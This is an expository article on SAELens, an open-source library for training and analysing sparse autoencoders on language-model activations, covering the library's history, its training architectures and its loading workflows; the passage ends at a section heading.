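# SAELens: the open-source library for training and analyzing sparse autoencoders

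## What is SAELens, and where did it come from?

SAELens is an open-source Python library for training sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of language models, and for loading and studying ones that other people have trained. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at one point in its network for one token of text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites such a vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Most of the library's users are researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it arrives at its output. The maintainers also want to help make AI systems safe and aligned, according to the documentation, Decode Research's *SAELens*.

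Joseph Bloom started SAELens in early 2024 during MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a mentored research program in AI safety. Decode Research, which also runs the interpretability website Neuronpedia, now maintains the library.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

In language models, the single neuron is a poor unit to study, though it is the obvious one. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and when it fires they can infer very little about what the model is representing.

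The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space and fits in more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly so. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the activations discussed below, typically have a cosine of about 0.04 (one over the square root of 768), so reading off one feature picks up only a little of another. This interference adds up when many features are active together, but it stays tolerable as long as each feature is rare, and most concepts are absent from most text. A neuron is one axis of this space. Many unrelated feature directions have a small component along it, which would explain why one neuron responds to both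 citations and Korean.

If that picture is right, the features are recoverable in principle, and an SAE is an attempt to recover them. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of numbers *f*, and its decoder turns *f* back into an approximation of *x*:

```
f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
```

The matrix W_enc has one row for each hidden unit, or latent, and each row measures how far *x* points in the direction that latent detects. The vector b_enc shifts each latent's threshold for firing. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either fires with positive strength or stays at zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The decoder multiplies each column by the matching entry of *f*, sums the results, and adds b_dec, a constant offset that the encoder subtracted at the start. The number of latents, called the width, is normally many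 times the number of dimensions in *x*.

Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁
```

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of *f* (all nonnegative) multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. The researcher really wants to keep L0 low, which is the average number of latents that fire on a token. But a count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the loss uses the sum instead. Raising λ increases sparsity but makes the reconstruction worse. The training code also has to control the length of the decoder's columns, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking *f* and scaling up W_dec to match.

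The L1 penalty is an imperfect stand-in for sparsity because it weakens the latents that should fire as well as those that shouldn't. In response to this bias, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed gated SAEs, one of several newer architectures, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. A deeper problem is that the loss doesn't measure meaning. A low loss shows that an SAE reconstructs activations from few latents, but it does not show that those latents match the model's own features.

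Anthropic's results prompted many attempts to replicate them outside the company. One of the earlier attempts, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, included trained weights and what its author called "scrappy" training code. Anyone who wanted SAEs for a full-sized model still had to write or patch together a lot of software.

### Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small

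Bloom was in that position in the winter of 2023–24, working at MATS under Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. On February 2, 2024, Bloom released 12 SAEs and the code that produced them in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024). GPT-2 small is a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, weak by later standards but well known in the field. Every layer reads from and adds to the model's residual stream, a running vector for each token. Each SAE reads the residual stream just before one of the 12 layers. The layers are numbered from zero, so the layer 0 SAE reads only the model's initial encoding of the tokens and their positions.

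The model card, jbloom's *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, gives the recipe. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and an expansion factor of 32 makes each SAE 24,576 latents wide. Bloom trained each one on 300 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with λ set to 0.00008. A selection of the results:

| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Latents alive | Model loss with reconstruction |
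|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.24 | 99.15% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.68 | 98.37% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 4 | 33.14 | 95.77% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 8 | 65.47 | 92.57% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 11 | 59.16 | 93.30% | 100% | 3.57 |

At layer 8, an average of 65.47 of the 24,576 latents fire on each token, or about 0.27%. The decoder uses their values to reconstruct the 768-number activation, capturing 92.57% of the variance. The last column reports a stricter test, in which Bloom replaced the real activation with the reconstruction, ran the rest of the model on it, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. GPT-2 small's loss is about 3.3 on its own and 3.45 with the layer 8 reconstruction. That increase in uncertainty is equivalent to going from choosing among roughly 27 equally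 likely tokens to choosing among 31 or 32.

Readers disagreed about whether such a loss was small. One commenter pointed out that an increase of 0.3, close to the worst in the set, is about the difference in loss between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They also noted that Bloom had spliced in one SAE at a time, and that the damage from several at once might add up. Another replied that the Pythia figures came from different text and a different tokenizer, so the two losses were not directly comparable, though something like the claim was probably true. Bloom largely accepted the criticism and offered to describe the reconstructions as good compared with earlier attempts. He was a former computational biologist and had compared SAEs to DNA sequencing in the post. In the comments he extended the analogy, saying that a sequence with one or two wrong letters can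 kill the bacterium that receives it, so a fairly accurate measurement may still do a lot of damage.

A normalized version of the loss would have made the SAEs look better. The training report that accompanied the post, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, includes such a score, where zero means deleting the residual stream, with a warning that it inflates the SAEs' apparent quality. Deleting the stream wrecks the model, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison.

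Bloom relied on dashboards for evidence that the latents meant something. These pages show the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. A layer 2 latent promoted the first names of presidents, one at layer 5 fired on short stretches of thanks or apology, and one at layer 10 fired on violence and conflict. These examples were hand-picked, and Bloom had not yet analyzed the SAEs in any depth. He also suggested a project for newcomers to find cases where the strongest examples give a misleading picture of a latent.

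### Ghost gradients and the bug

In the post, Bloom also explained how he had sped up training. A week earlier, he had needed 20 hours to train an SAE with about 50,000 latents on a billion tokens. The new SAEs, half as wide, took about 3 hours each. He credited three pieces of advice circulating among researchers: raising the learning rate gradually at the start, initializing b_dec to the geometric median of the activations (a kind of average that outliers barely affect), and, above all, using ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic.

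Ghost gradients are a way to revive dead latents, which have stopped firing on every input. ReLU holds a dead latent at zero, where its slope is also zero, so training cannot revive it. The older remedy, resampling, resets dead latents at intervals, but each reset makes the loss jump, and the run then needs time to settle again. With ghost gradients, the training code takes the latents that have not fired for 5,000 steps and runs them separately, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential is always positive, and its slope is never zero. The code compares the output of these latents with the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and adds the mismatch to the loss. The resulting gradient pushes the dead latents toward reconstructing what the other latents miss.

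Soon after the post was published, a reader found an error in Bloom's implementation. The code applied the exponential after ReLU instead of replacing ReLU with it. A dead latent's input to ReLU is negative, so ReLU returns zero, and the exponential of zero is one. Every dead latent therefore contributed the same constant whatever the text, and its encoder weights received no gradient from the term meant to revive them.

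Bloom ran further experiments and added the results to the post. The SAEs were still good, but not because of ghost gradients. Bloom had reduced the width at about the time he thought he had got the technique working, and narrower SAEs have fewer dead latents anyway, which hid the fault in the implementation. A correct implementation did reduce dead latents, and Bloom promised to add it to the library. The released numbers therefore still describe the 12 SAEs, but they are not evidence for the method the post first recommended. The accompanying training report also mentions "very strange oscillations" in runs with ghost gradients, which did not appear to harm the outcome.

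### The dispute over context length

A second challenge came from Sam Marks, who wrote another SAE codebase called dictionary_learning. He tried to reproduce the figures for layers 1 and 7 with his own evaluation code. His L0 values roughly matched Bloom's, but his losses with reconstructed activations were higher. At layer 1 he measured 5.95 where Bloom had 3.33, and at layer 7 he measured 4.29 where Bloom had 3.45. The layer 1 gap is large, since a loss of 5.95 corresponds to a choice among about 380 equally likely tokens, and 3.33 to a choice among 28. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be his or Bloom's.

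Bloom and Marks worked through possible explanations in the comments. Bloom suspected that Marks was reading activations from the wrong place, using different text, or counting padding tokens. Marks checked that his activations were identical to the ones Bloom's tools extracted, then repeated the test on OpenWebText and got 6.45 at layer 1, which was worse. Bloom's code did have one minor error. It computed the total variance without first subtracting the mean, which overstates explained variance, but the corrected figures were very close to the originals.

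Logan Riggs, another SAE researcher, found that the difference came from passage length. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, while Marks had used passages of any length. The reconstructions were as good as Bloom had reported within the first 128 tokens, but much worse after that. Once Marks limited his test to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's numbers.

Both sets of measurements were correct, but the SAEs did not generalize to longer text. The likely reason is that GPT-2 tracks word order by adding a separate learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so training on short passages leaves out the vectors for position 129 onward. Marks's own SAEs for a small Pythia model, which encodes position differently, did not fail this way, but Marks had also trained them on passages of varying length, so the comparison does not settle the cause. Later measurements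 over GPT-2's full 1,024-token window showed the same failure on long text, most severely in the early layers. The table above therefore holds only for passages of up to 128 tokens, which matters for anyone using the 12 SAEs on ordinary documents. Marks suggested that researchers report the loss both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths.

### From research code to a package

The code for this work was in mats_sae_training, a repository on Bloom's GitHub account. In the post, Bloom called the code "pretty crazy right now" and told readers they could mostly ignore it once they had the SAEs. The package's change log, kept by the software security company Safety, supports his description. Its early entries start with experiments on toy models and include "basic-lm-training-currently-broken" before ghost gradients appear.

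David Chanin did much of the work in the later part of that log. He added dependency management, type checking, tests and a guide for contributors, and broke up the main training function. Other people fixed the shuffling of stored activations, sped up the geometric median and made it possible to train several SAEs in one run. Chanin's pull request number 66 then turned the repository into an installable package, sae_lens, with automatic releases. The first version, 0.1.0, is dated April 6, 2024 on piwheels' *sae-lens* page, and version 1.0.0 followed three weeks later. Neuronpedia founder Johnny Lin's GitHub account, hijohnnylin, has a copy of the repository that still uses the old name, mats_sae_training, and has a label tracing it to SAELens.

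Bloom set out his aims in *SAE Lens*, the description that came with the first release. He wanted to speed up research on SAEs, make it feel like play, and build a community around it. He thought the code would be useful mainly because it would let people with relatively little expertise train SAEs, which is hard to do well. His other goals included more models, better measures of SAE quality, variants such as transcoders (which predict one activation from another instead of reconstructing the same one), and tools for changing individual latents to see what the model does. He wrote of the tests from the early days, "I have no idea whether they are currently working!" He also still advised users to always turn on ghost gradients.

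In the comments on the original post, Lin announced that he had generated activation data for more than 3,000 latents in each of the 12 layers and put them on Neuronpedia for anyone to browse and explain. He labeled the set RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Until then the site had centered on a game in which players explained single neurons. Players had written over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, but according to Neuronpedia's own history, the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, Lin dropped the game and refocused the site on interpretability researchers. The March post *Announcing Neuronpedia* described a year of funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, with Lin working full-time and Bloom helping with direction and product management. Lin also added code to Bloom's repository to generate and upload Neuronpedia's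 data, so the two projects were linked before the library had its present name.

### People and organization

By version 0.6.0, on April 21, 2024, the project's page on the Python Package Index, SAELens' *SAE Lens*, named two maintainers, Bloom and Chanin. The page still listed the same two in February 2025, but by then the project asked users to cite Bloom, Tigges and Chanin (2024), *SAELens*, which added Curt Tigges. Anthony Duong joined next. A December 2025 copy of the repository, Bloom, Tigges and colleagues (2024), *SAELens*, lists all four as maintainers and counts 58 contributors.

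The institution behind the library changed over the same period. Bloom cofounded Decode Research as a home for AI safety research infrastructure, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Bloom as a co-author with that affiliation in January 2025. The repository stayed on Bloom's personal account for longer, and the four maintainers were already listed there before it moved. The documentation's web addresses changed to Decode Research's account with version 6.19.0, on October 27, 2025, according to Decode Research's *Releases* (2025). Version 6, a redesign released three months earlier, had separated SAE training from the code specific to language models.

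Bloom no longer works at Decode Research, and his forum profile describes his role there in the past tense. He is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, according to MATS's *Joseph Bloom* page. Duong was reviewing code for the library in October 2025, and Tigges was still listed as a maintainer that December. Chanin has taken over the day-to-day development. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) called SAELens "Decode's library" and named Chanin as its active developer. Chanin also made the additions announced in April 2026 in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

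## How does SAELens train a sparse autoencoder?

To train an SAE, SAELens repeatedly feeds text to a language model, collects the activations at one chosen point, and adjusts the SAE slightly after each batch. The language model's weights never change. The worked example in SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* uses a very small model, a one-layer transformer with about 21 million parameters, and text from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger models.

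### One run, step by step

The researcher first chooses a model and a hook point, the named place in the model where SAELens reads activations. The names come from TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and changing the activations of language models. The example uses `blocks.0.hook_mlp_out`, the output of the feed-forward part of the model's only layer, where each token has a vector of 1,024 numbers. If TransformerLens does not support a model, SAELens can load it directly from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The hook names then follow the model's own code, so `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in GPT-2 becomes `transformer.h.1`.

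The SAE in the example has 16,384 latents, 16 for every dimension of the activation. Its encoder and decoder matrices have 16,777,216 parameters each, and the two offsets add 16,384 and 1,024. The total is 33,571,840 parameters, more than in the model the SAE is meant to explain.

SAELens takes its training text from a Hugging Face dataset. With streaming on, it downloads the text during training, so training starts without waiting for the full download and the whole dataset never has to be stored on disk. The dataset in the example is already tokenized. Tokenizing raw text during training can slow the run, and the library includes a tool to tokenize it beforehand.

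The program runs the model on 16 passages of 256 tokens at a time, which yields 4,096 activations. It gathers 64 such groups in a buffer, for a total of 262,144 activations, or about a gigabyte at 32-bit precision. It then shuffles the activations and draws training batches from them. Without shuffling, each batch would come from a handful of stories, and each update would pull the SAE toward whatever those stories had in common. According to the documentation, longer passages give better SAEs but slow the run. Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs broke down after 128 tokens, which is a good reason not to set the passage length too low.

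Each training step uses one batch of 4,096 activations, and the run has 30,000 steps, so it covers 122.88 million tokens. SAELens first multiplies all activations by a single constant that brings their average length to the square root of their dimension, here 32. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, gives the reason for this scaling: a given penalty coefficient then means the same thing for models of different sizes. The SAE encodes and reconstructs the batch, and the program computes the loss:

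```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,ᵢ‖
```

This is the standard L1 loss, except that the code multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder column, W_dec,ᵢ. Shrinking the value and lengthening the column to match therefore no longer lowers the penalty.

The Adam optimizer, which adapts each parameter's update size, then changes the weights. According to notes by the researcher Sam Stevens, nearly everyone who trains SAEs uses Adam, but labs have set the learning rate differently. Anthropic lowered it to zero over the last 20% of training, OpenAI did not lower it at all, and Google raised it gradually over the first 1,000 steps. The TinyStories run follows Anthropic, keeping the rate at 0.00005 for 24,000 steps and then lowering it linearly over the last 6,000. The penalty coefficient λ rises from zero to 5 over the first 1,500 steps. A full penalty from the start can make latents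 stop activating before they have learned a useful direction, and the gradual increase helps prevent this.

Every 30 steps, SAELens sends measurements to Weights & Biases, a commercial service for tracking training runs, and every 600 steps it adds a fuller evaluation. The researcher can watch L0, reconstruction error, explained variance and the number of dead latents during the run. At the end, one command saves the SAE in a ready-to-use form. Longer runs can also save checkpoints, and according to Decode Research's release notes, version 6.17.0 (October 2025) added the ability to resume from one if a run stops early.

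Researchers usually train several SAEs on the same activations to find good settings. SAELens can compute the activations once and store them, which avoids running the language model again for each SAE but takes a lot of disk space. Even the TinyStories run would need about 500 gigabytes at 32-bit precision, and a serious run uses more tokens and often longer vectors.

### How the architectures enforce sparsity

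The rest of the loop stays much the same when a researcher picks another architecture. What changes is mainly how the SAE decides which latents fire, and the loss that goes with it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the general loss as follows:

```
L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS + αL_aux
```

S penalizes codes that are not sparse, and L_aux is an optional term that keeps latents from dying. The library supports seven main choices, and its developers say which ones they would use.

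| Architecture | What the researcher sets | The developers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard L1 | Penalty coefficient | Legacy, but easy to train and good for learning |
| Gated | Penalty coefficient | Legacy |
| TopK | Latents per token | Legacy |
| BatchTopK | Average latents per token | State of the art and easy to train |
| JumpReLU | Penalty coefficient | State of the art, perhaps the best, but harder to train |
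| Matryoshka BatchTopK | Average latents per token, nested widths | State of the art, but takes some understanding |
| Matching Pursuit | Stopping rules | For research on SAEs themselves |

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage, which means that latents fire more weakly than they should. Suppose that a single latent, with a decoder column of length one, could reconstruct an activation perfectly by firing at 10. With the example's coefficient of 5, the loss at firing strength f is (10 − f)² + 5f, which is lowest at f = 7.5. The penalty has therefore reduced the correct value by a quarter. Gated SAEs reduce this effect by computing whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first computation, so it does not directly weaken the second.

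TopK SAEs use no sparsity penalty. The encoder computes a value for every latent, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. The researcher therefore chooses L0 directly through *k*, which defaults to 100. But every token gets the same number of latents, even though a comma probably needs fewer than a technical term.

Bussmann and colleagues relaxed that rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by applying the limit to the whole batch. With *k* at 100 and a batch of 4,096 tokens, the SAE keeps the 409,600 largest values across the batch, so one token may get 30 latents and another 200. In their tests on GPT-2 small and Google's Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK consistently reconstructed activations better than TopK.

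With BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. If this continued after training, a sentence processed alone could give different results from the same sentence processed with a thousand others. SAELens therefore estimates the typical cutoff during training and saves it as a fixed threshold. The finished SAE is a JumpReLU SAE, whose output for a token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Its average L0 on new text is only approximately *k*.

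### Two ways to train JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold θ. If *z* is the value the encoder computes for a latent, the rule is:

```
f = z   if z > θ
f = 0   otherwise
```

The activation function sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged, so it removes weak firings without shrinking strong ones. An SAE converted from BatchTopK has one threshold for all its latents, while JumpReLU training learns a separate one for each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the two approaches as nearly equivalent in practice, although separate thresholds should in theory help where latents need different ones.

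Learning the thresholds is the hard part. *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the architecture, penalizes L0 itself instead of a substitute such as L1. The penalty S is the number of latents above threshold, and this count has no useful gradient. The researchers therefore used a straight-through estimator, which applies an artificial slope when a latent's value falls within a narrow band around its threshold. The width of this band is set by the bandwidth. Values outside the band don't affect the threshold's update, so a very narrow band can make learning slow.

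SAELens' developers recommend training with this step loss on at least 2 billion tokens, about 16 times as many as in the TinyStories run. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a 2025 forum post by one of the developers, reports that L0 barely falls for roughly the first billion tokens and raising the coefficient seems to do nothing, so a run that will eventually succeed looks broken. That developer had never got the method to work on a toy model. If L0 still has not dropped by the end of training, the documentation recommends widening the band and perhaps raising the starting threshold.

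Anthropic's version replaces the count with a smooth curve:

```
S = Σᵢ tanh(4 fᵢ ‖W_dec,ᵢ‖)
```

For a decoder column of length one, the penalty is 0.38 for a latent firing at 0.1, 0.96 at 0.5, and almost exactly 1 at 10. Strong latents each add about 1 whatever their exact strength, so the penalty hardly shrinks them, but its slope at low activations still pushes weak latents toward zero. Anthropic also applies the artificial gradient to all the SAE's parameters, whereas DeepMind applied it only to the thresholds. Anthropic's band is much wider, at 2 compared with 0.01 in the SAELens example for the step loss. Another small term, the pre-act loss, penalizes latents that stay below their thresholds, so that dead latents can become active again. The sparsity penalty rises over the whole run instead of the first 5%.

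Anthropic published the recipe without code or benchmarks and warned that its researchers had not tested every choice separately. According to the forum post, most people ignored it. When the SAELens developer tried it, L0 responded to the coefficient much as it does in a standard L1 SAE. Training did not need the enormous token count, and the recipe worked even on toy models. This is a practitioner's report of several changes made together, so it does not show which of them made the difference.

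With JumpReLU, the researcher sets a penalty coefficient rather than a target L0, and may need several runs to find the coefficient that gives the desired sparsity. For their benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller that adjusts the coefficient during training until the SAE reaches a target L0, which removes much of BatchTopK's advantage in convenience.

### Nested and one-at-a-time SAEs

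A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is several SAEs of increasing width that share their latents. SAELens combines the idea with BatchTopK. The documentation's example has widths of 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all three:

```
L = ‖x − x̂₄₀₉₆‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₁₆₃₈₄‖² + αL_aux
```

Here x̂₄₀₉₆ is the reconstruction from the first 4,096 latents alone. Latent 20 contributes to all three reconstructions, while latent 10,000 contributes only to the last. The early latents have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones, so training tends to put common, general concepts first and rare, specific ones at the end. This is meant to reduce feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does. Training is slower, however, and there are more settings to choose. The developers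 also advise against very narrow inner levels because they make a latent more likely to mix correlated features, a problem called feature hedging.

Matching Pursuit SAEs change the encoder more drastically. They have no separate encoder matrix, and the program selects latents one at a time. At each step, it finds the decoder direction that best matches what remains of the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

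A two-dimensional example shows why Matching Pursuit subtracts each chosen direction's contribution before choosing the next. The activation is (5, 1), and the SAE has three directions, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), whose matches with the activation are 5, 4.6 and 1. A TopK encoder that used these matches and kept two latents would choose the first two, which largely duplicate each other. Matching Pursuit also chooses the first, but then subtracts its contribution, (5, 0), which leaves (0, 1). The third direction is now the best match, and it reconstructs the remainder exactly.

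This is slow, because every selection takes as much computation as a complete encoding in an ordinary SAE. The developers estimate that training and use are 10 to 100 times slower. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin reports that such an SAE for Gemma 2 2B can take more than 100 hours to train on an Nvidia H100, a high-end GPU, without a limit on the number of selections. A comparable conventional SAE takes about 2 hours. SAELens therefore adds a limit, which the original method lacked. With limits of 300 and 400 selections, training took roughly a day.

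The program also stops when the remainder becomes small enough or when it picks the same latent twice. The threshold for the remainder needs care because it does not scale with the size of the activations. The documentation uses 0.1 in its code example but mentions values as high as 50 in its advice, and Chanin used 30 and 50. Chanin preferred a simpler variant that makes a fixed number of selections for every token. It trained more than three times as fast and reconstructed slightly better. Chanin turns off the rule about repeated latents, which guarantees the full number of selections. The documentation's recipe for the same variant leaves the rule on, so the program can still stop early. Better reconstruction did not make these SAEs more useful in Chanin's other tests, and Chanin advises against them as a first choice for interpretability work.

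The developers' recent releases fit their advice. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 SAEs newly available on Neuronpedia for models in the Gemma, Olmo and Qwen families. Going by their names, six are Matryoshka SAEs and five are BatchTopK SAEs. The names of the other three, from a set called Qwen-Scope, do not include an architecture.

### Version 6 and the pace of change

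The library became harder to use as it added architectures. Before version 6, the settings for all architectures were grouped together, so many had no effect on the SAE a researcher was training. Version 6.0.0, released on July 14, 2025 according to the SAELens release list, gave each architecture its own class with its own options. For example, TopK has a *k* but no penalty coefficient. Researchers can add an architecture by writing a new class.

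SAE training is now separate from the language-model code, so the trainer needs only a supply of vectors, which can come from a language model, a vision model or synthetic data.

The SAELens migration guide lists ghost gradients, several ways to initialize the decoder, a noise setting and separate fine-tuning options among the features that version 6 removed. Some were redundant, such as setting an expansion factor as well as a width, and others were out of date. In February 2024, Bloom credited three pieces of advice for his faster training. Seventeen months later, SAELens no longer included two of them, ghost gradients and starting b_dec at the geometric median. b_dec now always starts at zero. The third, a gradual rise in the learning rate, is still available, but the TinyStories example sets it to zero steps.

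The advice on architectures changed even faster. In July 2025, SAELens' *Training SAEs* page presented L1 as the default and TopK as "a popular alternative". The current page still has that phrase, directly below a warning that TopK is a legacy architecture. Version 6 also raised the default JumpReLU bandwidth from 0.001 to 0.05 because the old value made the thresholds respond too slowly. Anthropic's recipe uses a bandwidth of 2.

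Frequent changes to SAELens make results harder to reproduce. According to Decode Research, version 6.14.0 started rescaling the decoder of TopK SAEs during training. Three days later, on October 13, 2025, version 6.15.0 added Matryoshka training, and five days after that, version 6.16.3 changed the Matryoshka implementation to match the one in Marks's dictionary_learning. To identify how someone trained an SAE, a reader therefore needs the SAELens version number as well as the name of the architecture.

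The pace of announcements has since slowed. In January 2026, Chanin and colleagues said that Neuronpedia's blog would cover the library from then on. The main addition that spring was SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations with known features, which Lin and colleagues announced in April. Neuronpedia's blog has no headline about a version 7 from then to November 9, 2026, so version 6 still appears to be the current design.

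### Practical limits

Training a decent SAE for a full-sized language model usually takes hours on one A100, an older Nvidia data-center GPU, according to the SAELens documentation. The developers warn that the default settings may not be the best for such a model. They suggest starting from the configuration file of an existing SAE, since SAEs trained with the library and uploaded to Hugging Face include their settings.

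Storing numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, halves the memory they need. But SAEs often train poorly in it, and the developers do not know why, so they recommend comparing the quality of the results before relying on it. They do recommend a separate setting, automatic mixed precision, which uses the shorter format only for selected calculations and makes training much faster on GPUs that support it. Compiling the SAE and the language model may speed up training further, though the developers call this "finicky".

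## How do researchers load, study and share sparse autoencoders with it?

The SAELens maintainers expect most users to load existing SAEs rather than train their own. Loading takes seconds, while training takes hours, and loading the same SAE lets different groups study the same latents. If each group trained its own SAE, they would have to work out which latents corresponded before they could compare results.

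### Loading

In most cases, researchers load an SAE with one function, `SAE.from_pretrained`. It takes the name of a release, which is a group of SAEs published together, and an identifier for one SAE in the group. SAELens' *Usage Guide* uses the release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical` and the identifier `layer_12/width_16k/canonical` as its running example. The release contains Google DeepMind's SAEs for the residual stream of the pretrained ("pt") version of Gemma 2 2B. The identifier specifies layer 12, a width of 16k and the default choice among several sparsity levels.

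The function looks up the release in the library's built-in registry, then downloads the files from Hugging Face. For an SAE outside the registry, the user gives a Hugging Face repository name instead of the release, and a path within that repository instead of the identifier. A configuration file stored with the weights records the input dimension, the width, the model, the hook point and the passage length used in training. The passage length is worth checking before using the SAE on long documents.

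Release names are easy to get wrong. The usage guide loads an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B from a release called `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-res`. Google's model card for the same SAEs, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives the release as `gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post`, and its sample code requests layer 12. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists SAEs in that group only at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. Google probably copied the sample from the card for the smallest Gemma 3 model, where layer 12 is one of the four. The sample is also written for the loading function as it was before version 6, when it returned three values. The function now returns only the SAE, though the old form still works with a warning.

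SAEs made with other code need a converter, which renames and rearranges the weights to fit SAELens' format. Some mismatches are obvious. In the code behind *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the encoder matrix has 16,384 rows and 2,304 columns, while SAELens stores it the other way round, and the program stops with an error if nobody transposes it. A mismatch in the arithmetic is more dangerous because the program keeps running. Many SAEs subtract the decoder offset b_dec from the activation before encoding it, but the same calculation can be written without the subtraction:

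```
W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc = W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)
```

McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs in the form on the left and released them in the form on the right, with the bracket stored as the new b_enc. Code that subtracts b_dec again shifts every latent's input by a constant, so the wrong latents fire. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) therefore ran each public SAE with the arithmetic of the library that trained it. SAELens includes converters for the releases in its registry, and users can write and contribute their own.

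### A passage through Gemma 2 2B

Suppose a researcher runs a passage of 128 tokens through Gemma 2 2B and collects the activations *x* at layer 12. Encoding and decoding take one line each:

```
f = sae.encode(x)     # 1 × 128 × 2,304   →  1 × 128 × 16,384
x̂ = sae.decode(f)     # 1 × 128 × 16,384  →  1 × 128 × 2,304
```

The 1 is the number of passages, 128 is the number of tokens in each, and 2,304 is the size of the model's residual stream. The encoder replaces each token's 2,304 numbers with 16,384, one for each latent ("16k" means 2¹⁴). The entry at (0, 5, 1000) is how strongly latent 1000 fires on the sixth token, since Python counts from zero. The array *f* has about 2.1 million entries, but if the L0 were 80, only about 10,000 would be above zero. The reconstruction has the same shape as the input, so subtracting it from the input gives the part the SAE did not reconstruct.

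The guide fills *x* with random numbers in this example. That is enough to check the shapes, but the resulting L0 and error don't reflect how the SAE handles text. Later examples use real sentences, and one lists the ten latents that activate most strongly on the last token of "The capital of France is".

### What a latent responds to and what it does

To find out what latent 1000 responds to, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE, keeps the tokens on which that latent fires most strongly, and reads them in context. Weaker examples are worth reading too, because a latent that looks specific in its strongest examples can also fire weakly on many kinds of text.

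The logit lens, which has its own SAELens tutorial, gives a quick estimate of the latent's effect on the output. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the same matrix. The latent promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The method skips the layers between the latent and the output, so it works best near the end of the model. A latent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B may act mostly through later layers, and its list of promoted tokens can then look like noise.

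Intervening in the model is a more direct test. `HookedSAETransformer`, SAELens' extension of the main TransformerLens model class, lets the researcher splice an SAE in at its hook point, either for one run or until the researcher removes it. The model runs as usual up to layer 12, the SAE encodes and reconstructs the activation, and the remaining layers continue from the result. Between encoding and reconstruction, the researcher can change *f*. Setting latent 1000 to zero on every token removes it, and multiplying its value amplifies it. If the latent stands for France, removing it should make "Paris" less likely after the sentence above and leave unrelated predictions unchanged.

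The developers warn users to load the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`. By default, TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights into a form that is easier to analyze. The model's predictions stay the same, but its internal activations change, and most SAEs were trained on the original activations.

### Why the error goes back in

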